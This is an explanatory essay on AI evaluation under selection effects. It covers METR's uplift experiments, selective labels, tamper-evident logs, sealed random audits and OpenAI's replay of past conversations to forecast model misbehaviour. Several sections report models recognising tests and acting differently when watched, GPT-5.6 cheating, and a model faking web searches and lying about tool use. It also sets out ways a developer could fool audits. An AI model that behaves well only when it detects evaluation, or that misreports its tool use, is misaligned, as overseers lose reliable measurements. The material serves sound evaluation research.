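Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. The larger problem is which tasks the programmers submitted. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Other programmers refused to join the experiment.

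The 30% to 50% range is the share of programmers who withheld some tasks. METR doesn't give the share of tasks withheld, though it believes only a minority were affected. It attributes the change mainly to programmers expecting more from AI, and thinks the pay cut probably contributed. Since AI probably helps a lot on the missing tasks, METR thinks its estimates understate the speed-up. It believes programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

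### A fair coin on a shorter list

The coin flip still made the comparison fair for the tasks that were submitted. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Doing all ten takes 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, they take 16 hours either way, and even a perfectly run experiment would find that AI makes no difference.

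That finding is correct for the eight tasks. A coin flip prevents anyone from giving the easy tasks to one group and the hard ones to the other, but only among tasks on the list. If w is the share of tasks that programmers submit, the average effect over all tasks is

w × (average effect on submitted tasks) + (1 − w) × (average effect on held-back tasks).

The experiment estimates only the effect on submitted tasks. More tasks or more programmers would make that estimate more precise but would add no information about the tasks people held back.

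Unfinished tasks also weakened the random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that would take longest by hand, the average time without AI comes out too short, which again makes AI look less useful. METR considers this less serious than the problem of tasks that were never submitted. It also had trouble measuring time, because programmers who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) often work on something else while the agent runs.

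Publishing a hash of each programmer's list before the coin flips would not have recovered the missing tasks, because the programmer would already have left the 20-hour tasks off it.

### Old tasks and new tasks

Even if the programmers had submitted everything, METR would have had to decide which tasks the result should describe, because people with AI choose different work. In a later note on productivity, METR (2026) separates the time AI saves on tasks people would do without it from the time it saves on tasks they choose once they have it. The gain in the value of their work differs from both.

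METR's example is an engineer who works eight hours. Without AI, each document and each code change takes an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight changes. The old tasks take eight hours without AI and six with it, a 33% gain in speed. The new tasks take twelve hours without AI and eight with it, a 50% gain.

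The gain in value falls between these two figures if, among other assumptions, people choose their work well and correctly judge how much AI helps. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The three figures move further apart when AI helps more. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR calls a task a "Cadillac Task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest.

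The assumption that people judge AI's help correctly is doubtful, given how wrong the programmers in the first experiment were. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the order of the figures. In a footnote to a survey report, METR (2026) adds that the tasks in both experiments were probably a mixture of what people would choose without AI and what they would choose with it, so it is unclear which of these gains the experiments measured.

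### Four ways a system changes its cases

Nobody in METR's experiment cheated, but AI can change which tasks people submit whenever evaluators collect cases while people are using the system. A commitment made before the system acts protects cases that already exist. If an evaluator had hashed a project's list of open bugs in 2021, nobody could have altered that list in response to the AI tools of 2025.

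Committing to a rule for choosing later cases gives a weaker guarantee than committing to the cases themselves. Rules such as "flip a coin for every task a programmer submits" and "draw 400 of next month's conversations using a beacon" draw fairly from the cases that turn up, but the system may already have influenced which cases those are. This can happen in four ways.

**Users change which tasks they submit.** The programmers withheld their most tedious tasks from the coin flip. Similarly, a shop's customers might stop asking its assistant about refunds after a few bad answers. The log would then contain fewer refund questions and fewer failures, although the assistant had not improved. Conversely, people who come to trust an assistant may give it harder problems.

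**Decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.** Researchers call this the selective labels problem (a label is the correct answer or eventual outcome for a case). A lender that uses AI to screen loan applications learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

Moderation systems have the same problem. Suppose a system checks 10,000 posts and flags 500 as harmful, and human reviewers confirm 450 of them, so 90% of its flags are correct. We still don't know what share of the harmful posts it catches, because nobody reviewed the other 9,500. If 1% of those are harmful, the system missed 95 posts and caught 83% of the harmful ones. If 5% are harmful, it missed 475 and caught less than half. A fair sample of the reviewed posts can't distinguish these possibilities, however large it is.

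**Deployment changes the world.** A prediction can alter the thing it predicts, as when a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road and causes a traffic jam. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors gave this the name performative prediction. In their framework, θ stands for a system and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people use that system. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or cost, when system θ handles case z, then the performative risk is

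PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, this is the failure rate in use. The system θ appears twice because it handles the cases and also influences which cases arise. Testing a new system θ₁ on cases collected under an older system θ₀ measures the average of ℓ(z; θ₁) over D(θ₀), which can be quite different from θ₁'s failure rate after launch.

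The difference can be large. Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 95% of attempts made by one method and 30% of attempts made by another. In a month when criminals make 100 attempts by the first method and 20 by the second, it catches 101 of 120, or 84%. Once the criminals notice that the second method works better, they make 20 attempts a month by the first and 100 by the second. The same detector now catches only 49 of 120, or 41%. Each percentage is accurate, but only for the month in which it was measured.

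No sampling rule fixes this, because the cases the bank will face next year don't exist yet. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a paper on regulating AI by how people use it, proposes several safeguards for auditing deployed systems but leaves this problem open. A system that influences which cases it receives can face one mixture of cases during the audit and another afterwards. A company could then be penalized for misdeclaring the mixture because of a change it caused but did not declare.

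**The system or its developer affects the records.** A service might save a conversation only when it ends normally, which leaves out every crash. An agent that writes its own activity log may omit failed attempts. A developer can delete records after a week, or count only the conversations that customers rated. It can also change the system during the test, as Meta did, so the records cover several systems under one name.

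Some of these effects make a system look worse. The programmers' choices made AI look less useful, and the criminals' adaptation lowered the detector's score. An evaluator who knows only that cases are missing therefore can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

### When half the failures leave no record

Suppose a company's assistant handles 10,000 requests and fails on 1,000 of them, a true failure rate of 10%. Half of the failures are crashes that happen before the software saves anything. The log contains 9,500 cases, of which 500 are failures, so the logged failure rate is 5.3%.

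In a correctly run evaluation, the company then commits to the log, a randomness beacon picks the cases, independent graders score them, and the evaluator publishes every result. The table shows where the estimate will usually fall.

| Cases sampled | Range of the estimate in about 95% of draws |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% to 9.6% |
| 400 | 3.1% to 7.4% |
| 1,600 | 4.3% to 6.3% |
| All 9,500 | exactly 5.3% |

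Every row is centred on 5.3%, so a larger sample reduces the random error without bringing the estimate any closer to 10%. An evaluator who reads the whole log has no sampling error and is still wrong by almost half. A larger sample also narrows the interval, which makes the wrong figure look precise, when a wide interval might have made readers cautious.

The evaluator can do better if they know how many cases are missing. Let μ be the missing share, r the failure rate among recorded cases and q the failure rate among missing ones. The true failure rate is

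p = (1 − μ)·r + μ·q.

Nobody knows q, but it must lie between 0, if every missing case was a success, and 1, if every missing case was a failure. Therefore

(1 − μ)·r ≤ p ≤ (1 − μ)·r + μ.

In the example, μ is 5% and r is 5.3%, so (1 − μ)·r is 500 / 10,000, or 5%. This puts the true rate between 5% and 10%. The true rate is 10%, the top of the range, because every missing case was a failure. This is the same logic as the auditors' rule of asking what would follow if every item they couldn't examine were wrong.

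The two bounds are always μ apart. When the evaluator reads only part of the log, uncertainty about r adds to that width, and sampling more of the log reduces only this added part. With 400 cases, the bounds widen to roughly 3% and 12%.

Bounds this wide are enough to support a claim that the assistant fails on no more than 10% of requests, but not a claim of "under 8%". The evaluator also can't tell from them whether this assistant is better than a rival with complete records and a failure rate of 7%.

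deVadoss cites a related result about decisions. If an audit can't reach a share ρ of the cases a system will face, the worst-case loss from choosing wrongly on the basis of that audit is at least ρ/2, however precise the audit is elsewhere. For a missing 5%, that is at least 2.5 failures per 100 cases.

A few of the missing cases can be more informative than thousands of recorded ones. Suppose the evaluator contacts 50 randomly chosen customers whose conversations were not recorded and learns that the assistant failed all 50. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that at least 94% of the missing cases were failures. Combined with the full log, this raises the lower bound on the overall failure rate from 5% to 9.7%.

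Without the total number of requests, the evaluator can't set useful bounds on the true rate. If 9,500 cases were missing instead of 500, the rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 52.6%. The method also requires an outcome with fixed limits, such as whether a case failed. It is much less useful to METR because a task that a programmer held back could take 20 hours by hand or 200.

### Cases the system could not have influenced

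The simplest remedy is to use cases that predate the system. A shop that launches an assistant in March can test it on questions that customers sent to human staff in January. The assistant can't have discouraged anyone from asking them, and the staff's records don't depend on whether the assistant crashes.

Old cases have three weaknesses. They may be in the training data, especially if they were public. They also test the system on the work people used to bring, and METR's comparison of old and new tasks suggests this can differ a lot from what people bring now. Finally, longer conversations don't replay well, because the customer's later messages respond to what the human employee wrote and no longer fit once the assistant gives a different first answer.

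The evaluator can also choose one task and give it to everyone. METR did this in a pilot published in November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

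Participants in this design could not hold back tasks and never had to work without AI, so they had less reason to refuse. However, the result covers only one task and compares two models with each other rather than with unaided work. Choosing the task for everyone also gives the evaluator more influence. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment, in which programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server, because the task is unlike most programming and the AI had probably seen many similar examples in training.

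### Records that reveal what is missing

When the cases have to come from real use, someone other than the developer can keep the records. deVadoss points to cloud providers and app stores, which can observe the traffic a system receives. If a provider counts 10,000 requests, the developer can't easily claim there were 9,500. But a cloud provider usually can't tell whether the customer received a correct answer, and it may have a stake in the result, as Google did when it hosted the test of its own model. deVadoss leaves open how society should supervise these record keepers.

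If the developer keeps the log, it can commit to each event as it occurs. Let e_i be the i-th entry in the log and s_i a fresh salt. The developer computes

h_i = SHA-256(s_i ‖ e_i) and c_i = SHA-256(c_{i−1} ‖ h_i),

so every value c_i depends on all the entries before it. The developer publishes the latest value every minute, where outsiders can save it. Removing the fortieth entry a week later would change every value after it, including the published ones. Publishing on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, also prevents competitors from reading the company's workload off the times of publication. At audit time the developer hands over the list of h_i values. The auditor recomputes the chain, counts the entries and draws a random sample for the developer to open.

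This makes later deletion detectable, but it doesn't force the developer to record an event. In the example, the 500 crashes would never enter the chain, and the remaining 9,500 entries would pass every check.

The developer can close much of this gap by logging each request when it arrives, before anyone knows whether the case will be a failure, and adding the outcome as a second entry. The 500 crashes would then appear as requests without an outcome, so the evaluator would know that 5% of outcomes were missing. The evaluator could report a failure rate between 5% and 10%, or report 10% under a preregistered rule that counts every missing outcome as a failure.

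A dishonest developer could still skip the first entry for some requests. To catch this, the service could give each user a receipt containing the h_i value, and the evaluator could send test requests and look for them in the log. If the developer omits 5% of requests and can't recognise the test requests, 50 of them have a 92% chance of exposing at least one omission.

Evaluators can also compare the log's total with a count from another source, such as the model provider's invoice, the number of support tickets or the number of refunds paid. Election officials similarly compare the number of ballots with the list of people who voted. If the invoice lists 10,000 requests and the log lists 9,500, the evaluator knows that 5% are missing from the log and can use that share to calculate the bounds.

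The log's total can match the invoice even when failures are missing from the log. A company could replace the 500 lost failures with 500 invented successes, and the log would then agree with the invoice and show a failure rate of 5%. Comparing counts by hour or by customer makes this substitution harder. The invoice would also omit requests that the company diverted to human staff before they reached the model, so the evaluator needs a count taken as early as possible, ideally when the customer first makes contact.

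METR could use a version of this method, because the programmers submit finished work through their projects' normal systems. It could compare each programmer's task list with everything that programmer completed in the same months. The comparison would show how many tasks were missing from the list and what kind they were, but not how long they would have taken without AI. It would also miss work the programmer decided not to do.

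### Switching the system off at random

None of these records show what would have happened without the system. To learn that, an evaluator has to withhold the system from randomly chosen cases. A shop could send a random 5% of customers to human staff and compare what the two groups ask, how often they come back and how many receive the right refund.

The method also helps with selective labels. In the moderation example, the evaluator can ask people to review a random 500 of the 9,500 posts that the system didn't flag. If 10 of them are harmful, then about 2% of the unflagged posts are harmful, or about 190, and the system catches around 70% of harmful posts. This takes only the reviewers' time. A lender that refuses 5,000 applicants could similarly approve a random 100 of them, but this is more expensive. If 12 of those fail to repay, the lender learns that about 12% of the refused applicants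 would have defaulted, but it has made 12 bad loans to find out.

Withholding the system from some cases is less effective when its deployment has changed those cases too. If a bank turns off its fraud detector for a random 5% of accounts, the criminals attacking those accounts have already adapted to the detector on the other 95%. To avoid this, the bank would have to turn it off for whole regions or periods, which leaves few regions or periods to compare and exposes many customers to fraud.

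People may also refuse to give the system up, which undermined METR's second experiment. A coin flip withheld AI from half of the tasks, and the programmers responded by changing which tasks they submitted. A smaller chance of losing AI might reduce that temptation. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, losing AI adds 18 hours. With a 50% chance of losing AI, that is 9 extra hours on average, but with a 10% chance it is only 1.8. However, an experiment that withholds AI from 10% of tasks needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as one that withholds it from half to get the same margin of error.

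METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop programmers from withholding individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part. Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to stop using AI. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. However, these are self-reports, and programmers in the first experiment overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points.

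METR warns that experiments of this kind may become increasingly expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI grows as the tools improve.

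## Audit cases drawn secretly from real use

The programmers in METR's experiments knew they were being studied, and many changed what they submitted because of it. An AI system can also behave differently if it recognises a test. Drawing cases at random from a private test set doesn't help, because the system may recognise every case in the set as a test. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss proposes drawing cases from the system's real work instead, at positions that only the evaluator knows until the work is done.

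### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%; guessing would give 50%. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. These figures measure this ability when models are asked to use it, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act on the thought.

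Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Researchers have changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal signals of being tested, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect vary between models. It also cites work on reasoning models that anyone can download, where adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

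A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. OpenAI's documentation for the model cautions that this isn't necessarily good news. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

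Evaluators can't simply adjust their scores for this, because the error can raise or lower them. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it assumes a simulation has no consequences.

### The sealed audit step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a shop's AI assistant fails on fewer than 5% of requests and plans to score 400 of the next 10,000.

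1. The evaluator secretly draws 400 different numbers between 1 and 10,000 at random. These are the positions of the requests to be scored.
2. Before the first request arrives, the evaluator adds a salt to the list of positions, hashes it and publishes the hash.
3. The assistant answers all 10,000 requests as usual, and someone records them in order of arrival.
4. Independent graders score the answers at the 400 chosen positions.
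5. The evaluator publishes the positions and the salt with the results, and anyone can check them against the hash.

In deVadoss's version, the assistant passes if it fails at most 11 of the 400 cases, one fewer than the sample plan for the shop's preregistered test allows. A system that fails 5% of the time then has less than a 2.5% chance of passing.

The commitment has to be both hiding and binding. If the developer could work out the positions, it could send those 400 requests to human staff and leave the assistant to mishandle the rest, so publishing the positions openly would not work, even though it would be binding. If the evaluator could change the positions afterwards, they could choose cases that made the assistant look better or worse. With a true failure rate of 6%, the record holds about 9,400 successes, more than enough to fill a sample of 400. Keeping the positions in a drawer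 would hide them from the developer but would not stop the evaluator from changing them.

### What the proposition guarantees

deVadoss proves that the sample's failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate across all the requests in the audit. When request number i arrives, the system knows the request, everything it has seen before and the published hash. None of this reveals whether i is on the list, so the system can't behave differently on the requests that count. The chance of failure on a sampled request is therefore the same as on any other, and the evaluator's usual statistical limits apply.

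Ordinary tests give no such assurance. Let p be the failure rate in real use, d the chance that the system recognises a test case, and ε the share by which recognition reduces its failures. The failure rate on the test is then

p(1 − dε).

If p is 6%, but the system recognises every case and recognition prevents 60% of failures, the test shows a failure rate of 2.4%. The expected number of failures falls from 24 to about 10, so the system will probably pass.

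The proposition also gives a way to judge evaluators. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a failure rate r, and someone later scores the forecast by its average squared error on the sampled requests, counting each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p, so an evaluator does best by forecasting p, the failure rate in real use. If the scores came from recognisable tests, the evaluator in the example would do best by forecasting 2.4%.

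The proof assumes that the commitment is secure and that the system acts only on what it has seen so far and what is public. It also assumes that graders can judge the answers afterwards without revealing to the system which ones they examine. An evaluator who asks the developer for conversation 4,217 while the assistant is still working reveals that this conversation is an audit case. The developer should therefore hand over the full record at the end, or a third party should hold it.

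The commitment doesn't stop the evaluator from publishing several hashes and later revealing the cases behind only one, so the audit also needs a rule like NoCherry's that allows only one named commitment. The commitment also doesn't prove that the evaluator drew the positions at random. To prove this, the evaluator could commit to a secret seed, wait for the next value of a randomness beacon and derive the positions from both. The evaluator couldn't steer the draw because they would have chosen the seed before the beacon value was known, and keeping the seed secret would prevent the developer from computing the positions.

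An evaluator could also wait until all 10,000 answers are in a committed log and then use a randomness beacon to draw the positions to audit. Nobody could act on the positions before the draw because they wouldn't exist yet. But someone would have to keep every conversation until the draw, whereas an evaluator with sealed positions and access to the traffic could copy only the chosen 400.

With either method, the guarantee covers only the 10,000 requests in the audit. Publishing the hash reveals that an audit is under way, so a system could be careful during the audit and then stop. Continuous audits would remove this opportunity.

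### A calculation, not a field test

deVadoss calculated how often a system that should fail the audit would pass it. The limit is 5%, the evaluator scores 400 cases, and recognition prevents 60% of failures.

| True failure rate | Test, no cases recognised | Test, half recognised | Test, all recognised | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.743 | 0.002 |
| 8% | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.371 | 0.000 |
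| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

A system that fails 6% of the time and recognises every test would wrongly pass about three times in four, but the sealed audit would pass it about once in 500 attempts.

deVadoss tested no real system. The figures follow from the formula and from an assumed effect of 60%, which isn't a measurement of any model. If recognition prevented only 20% of failures, the same system would pass about 3% of the time instead of 74%. The table therefore shows how much harm recognition could do, not how much it does.

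As a next step, deVadoss proposes auditing a real software agent on tasks that a program can score. Researchers would deliberately leak the audit positions to some degree and measure whether the agent behaves better at those positions. If it doesn't, the argument for sealing the audit would be weaker.

### A developer who declares an easy mix

A sealed audit needs a system already in use. Before launch, the evaluator has to rely on a forecast of what people will ask, and the developer may supply that forecast.

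Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 2% of questions about opening hours and 10% of refund disputes. If customers ask equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate is 6%. But if the developer declares that 90% of questions will be about opening hours, the evaluator draws test cases in that proportion and measures a failure rate of about 2.8%. Each test case is genuine, and the assistant is more likely than not to pass.

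deVadoss suggests charging the developer according to how well the declared mix predicts the real one. For each real request, the developer's score is the sum of the squared differences between the declared shares and what happened, with 1 for the kind of request that arrived and 0 for the others. Lower is better. An honest developer in the example scores 0.5 on average. One who declares 90% opening hours scores 0.02 for each question about opening hours and 1.62 for each refund dispute, or 0.82 on average. The regulator multiplies the score by a penalty weight λ and charges the result.

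This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast has the best expected score. The extra cost of a false declaration is λ times the squared distance between the declared and real mixes, here 0.32λ. If a certificate is worth V to the developer, no false declaration can gain more than V, so the developer won't choose one that costs more than that. deVadoss derives from this that the certificate can understate the real failure rate by at most

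½ (p_max − p_min) √(C·V/λ),

where C is the number of kinds of request, and p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest failure rates among them. With two kinds, an 8-point difference between them and λ equal to 10V, the limit is 1.8 percentage points. Quadrupling the penalty halves it.

The penalty doesn't remove the distortion, because it shrinks faster than the benefit as a lie gets smaller. Reducing a small lie to a tenth of its size cuts the penalty to a hundredth but the benefit only to about a tenth. So whenever shifting the declared mix improves the chance of passing, the benefit of some small lie exceeds its penalty, however high the penalty is set.

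deVadoss simulated this in 500 invented markets with eight kinds of request each, setting V to 1. In 421 of them the true failure rate was above the limit, so a certificate would be wrong.

| Penalty weight λ | Developers who declare honestly | Chance of a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2% |

At a weight of 10, about one developer in eight is still not fully honest in the declaration, but wrong certificates are almost as rare as they would be if every developer were honest. Making every developer honest would take a weight of up to 939.

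The regulator must be able to see the real requests and sort them into the declared kinds. A developer can also avoid the penalty by defining the kinds too broadly. If "refund questions" covers both simple queries and bitter disputes, the developer can test the assistant only on the simple queries and still declare the correct share of refund questions.

### Two attacks with no answer yet

deVadoss leaves two problems open. If the developer controls the grading, it doesn't need to know which cases count. Graders who excuse 60% of the failures they see have exactly the same effect as a system that recognises every test and avoids 60% of its failures. A system with a true failure rate of 6% would again pass with probability 0.743, although the positions were random and secret. Independent graders are the obvious remedy, but they also need unaltered records, and the developer often holds those.

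The other open problem is performative prediction, in which the system changes what people ask it later. The sealed audit would still be accurate for the earlier requests, but the developer could incur a penalty even if it had honestly declared its mix of requests. Waiving the penalty for such changes would give dishonest developers an excuse for misstating their mix.

This can also happen within a single conversation. Suppose a vague answer leads a customer to send three more messages, and the assistant handles all three well. If the evaluator samples individual messages, the three extra successes lower the measured failure rate. Sampling whole conversations avoids this distortion.

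### Privacy, rare harms and slow results

In a sealed audit, graders read conversations that people didn't write for them. Some customers will refuse to allow this, and they may be the ones who ask about debts or illnesses. The evaluator can leave their conversations out, but the result then describes only the people who agreed. Outsiders can check the positions against the hash but usually can't read the conversations, so they have to trust the grading.

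Like any random sample, a sealed audit can easily miss rare harms. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 requests, the evaluator would need to score about 300,000, rather than 400, to have a 95% chance of seeing an example.

Problems that affect a small group are almost as easy to miss. In another of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails on 15% of requests from a group that makes 1% of all requests, and on 2% of everyone else's. An audit of 400 cases still certifies the system 85% of the time, because only about four of those cases come from the group. To support a claim about the group itself, an evaluator needs 312 of its requests, or 31,200 requests in total if everyone is sampled in proportion.

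Some failures take time to appear. A customer may not discover for a month that the assistant gave the wrong refund deadline, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The evaluator has to keep the positions secret until the outcome is final, because a developer who learned them early could quietly refund those 400 customers. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the outcome is final. deVadoss's simulations include neither delayed outcomes nor grading errors.

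All of this happens after launch, when any failure has already affected a real person. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate earlier.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI gets such an estimate by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use.

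The tested model can't have influenced which cases exist, because the opening part of each conversation predates it, but the older model that wrote the earlier replies may have.

Across three releases, the forecasts were usually about the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15. The table shows the three closest and three furthest forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

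| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked mattered less, at least over the few months between these models. They warn that this may not hold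 when a new model can do very different things.

### What the preregistered test found

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the replay software after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they first looked at the real rates. They then found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made their method look better than it was. They published the results at each stage, so readers can see how much the changes mattered.

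Their main prediction was that replay would be more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The data didn't support this. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average error, by the registered measure, was no lower (p = 0.66).

OpenAI's announcement emphasises the cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay beat the simple guess in 8 of those 11. But a developer learns which rates changed that much only after release, so it can't know beforehand which forecasts to prefer. Emphasising these cases is a milder form of choosing cases after seeing the outcomes.

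The second prediction was that replay would beat OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult conversations. It did for six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour both methods covered (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. The difficult conversations also serve a different purpose. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

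Replayed conversations looked much less like tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for each of six groups of conventional tests. However, the replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2 itself. Before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it didn't write them. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the traces of the original model.

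### Who can check the result

OpenAI drew the sample, ran the models and supplied the grader. It left out business customers, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, and conversations with attachments. The forecasts describe only the remaining conversations, which outsiders can't inspect.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a substitute that anyone can use. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they are much less accurate for models that use tools or carry out long tasks. Sheahan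 and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such work than for the rest.

They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have been "marking its own homework" and favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

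Replay can miss rare harms, as a sealed audit can, though it works on a larger scale. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered together with the findings on test recognition.

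A developer could combine the two methods by publishing a forecast from replayed conversations before release and letting an outside evaluator check it with a sealed audit afterwards. OpenAI already compares its forecasts with real use, but it chooses the sample and does the grading itself.
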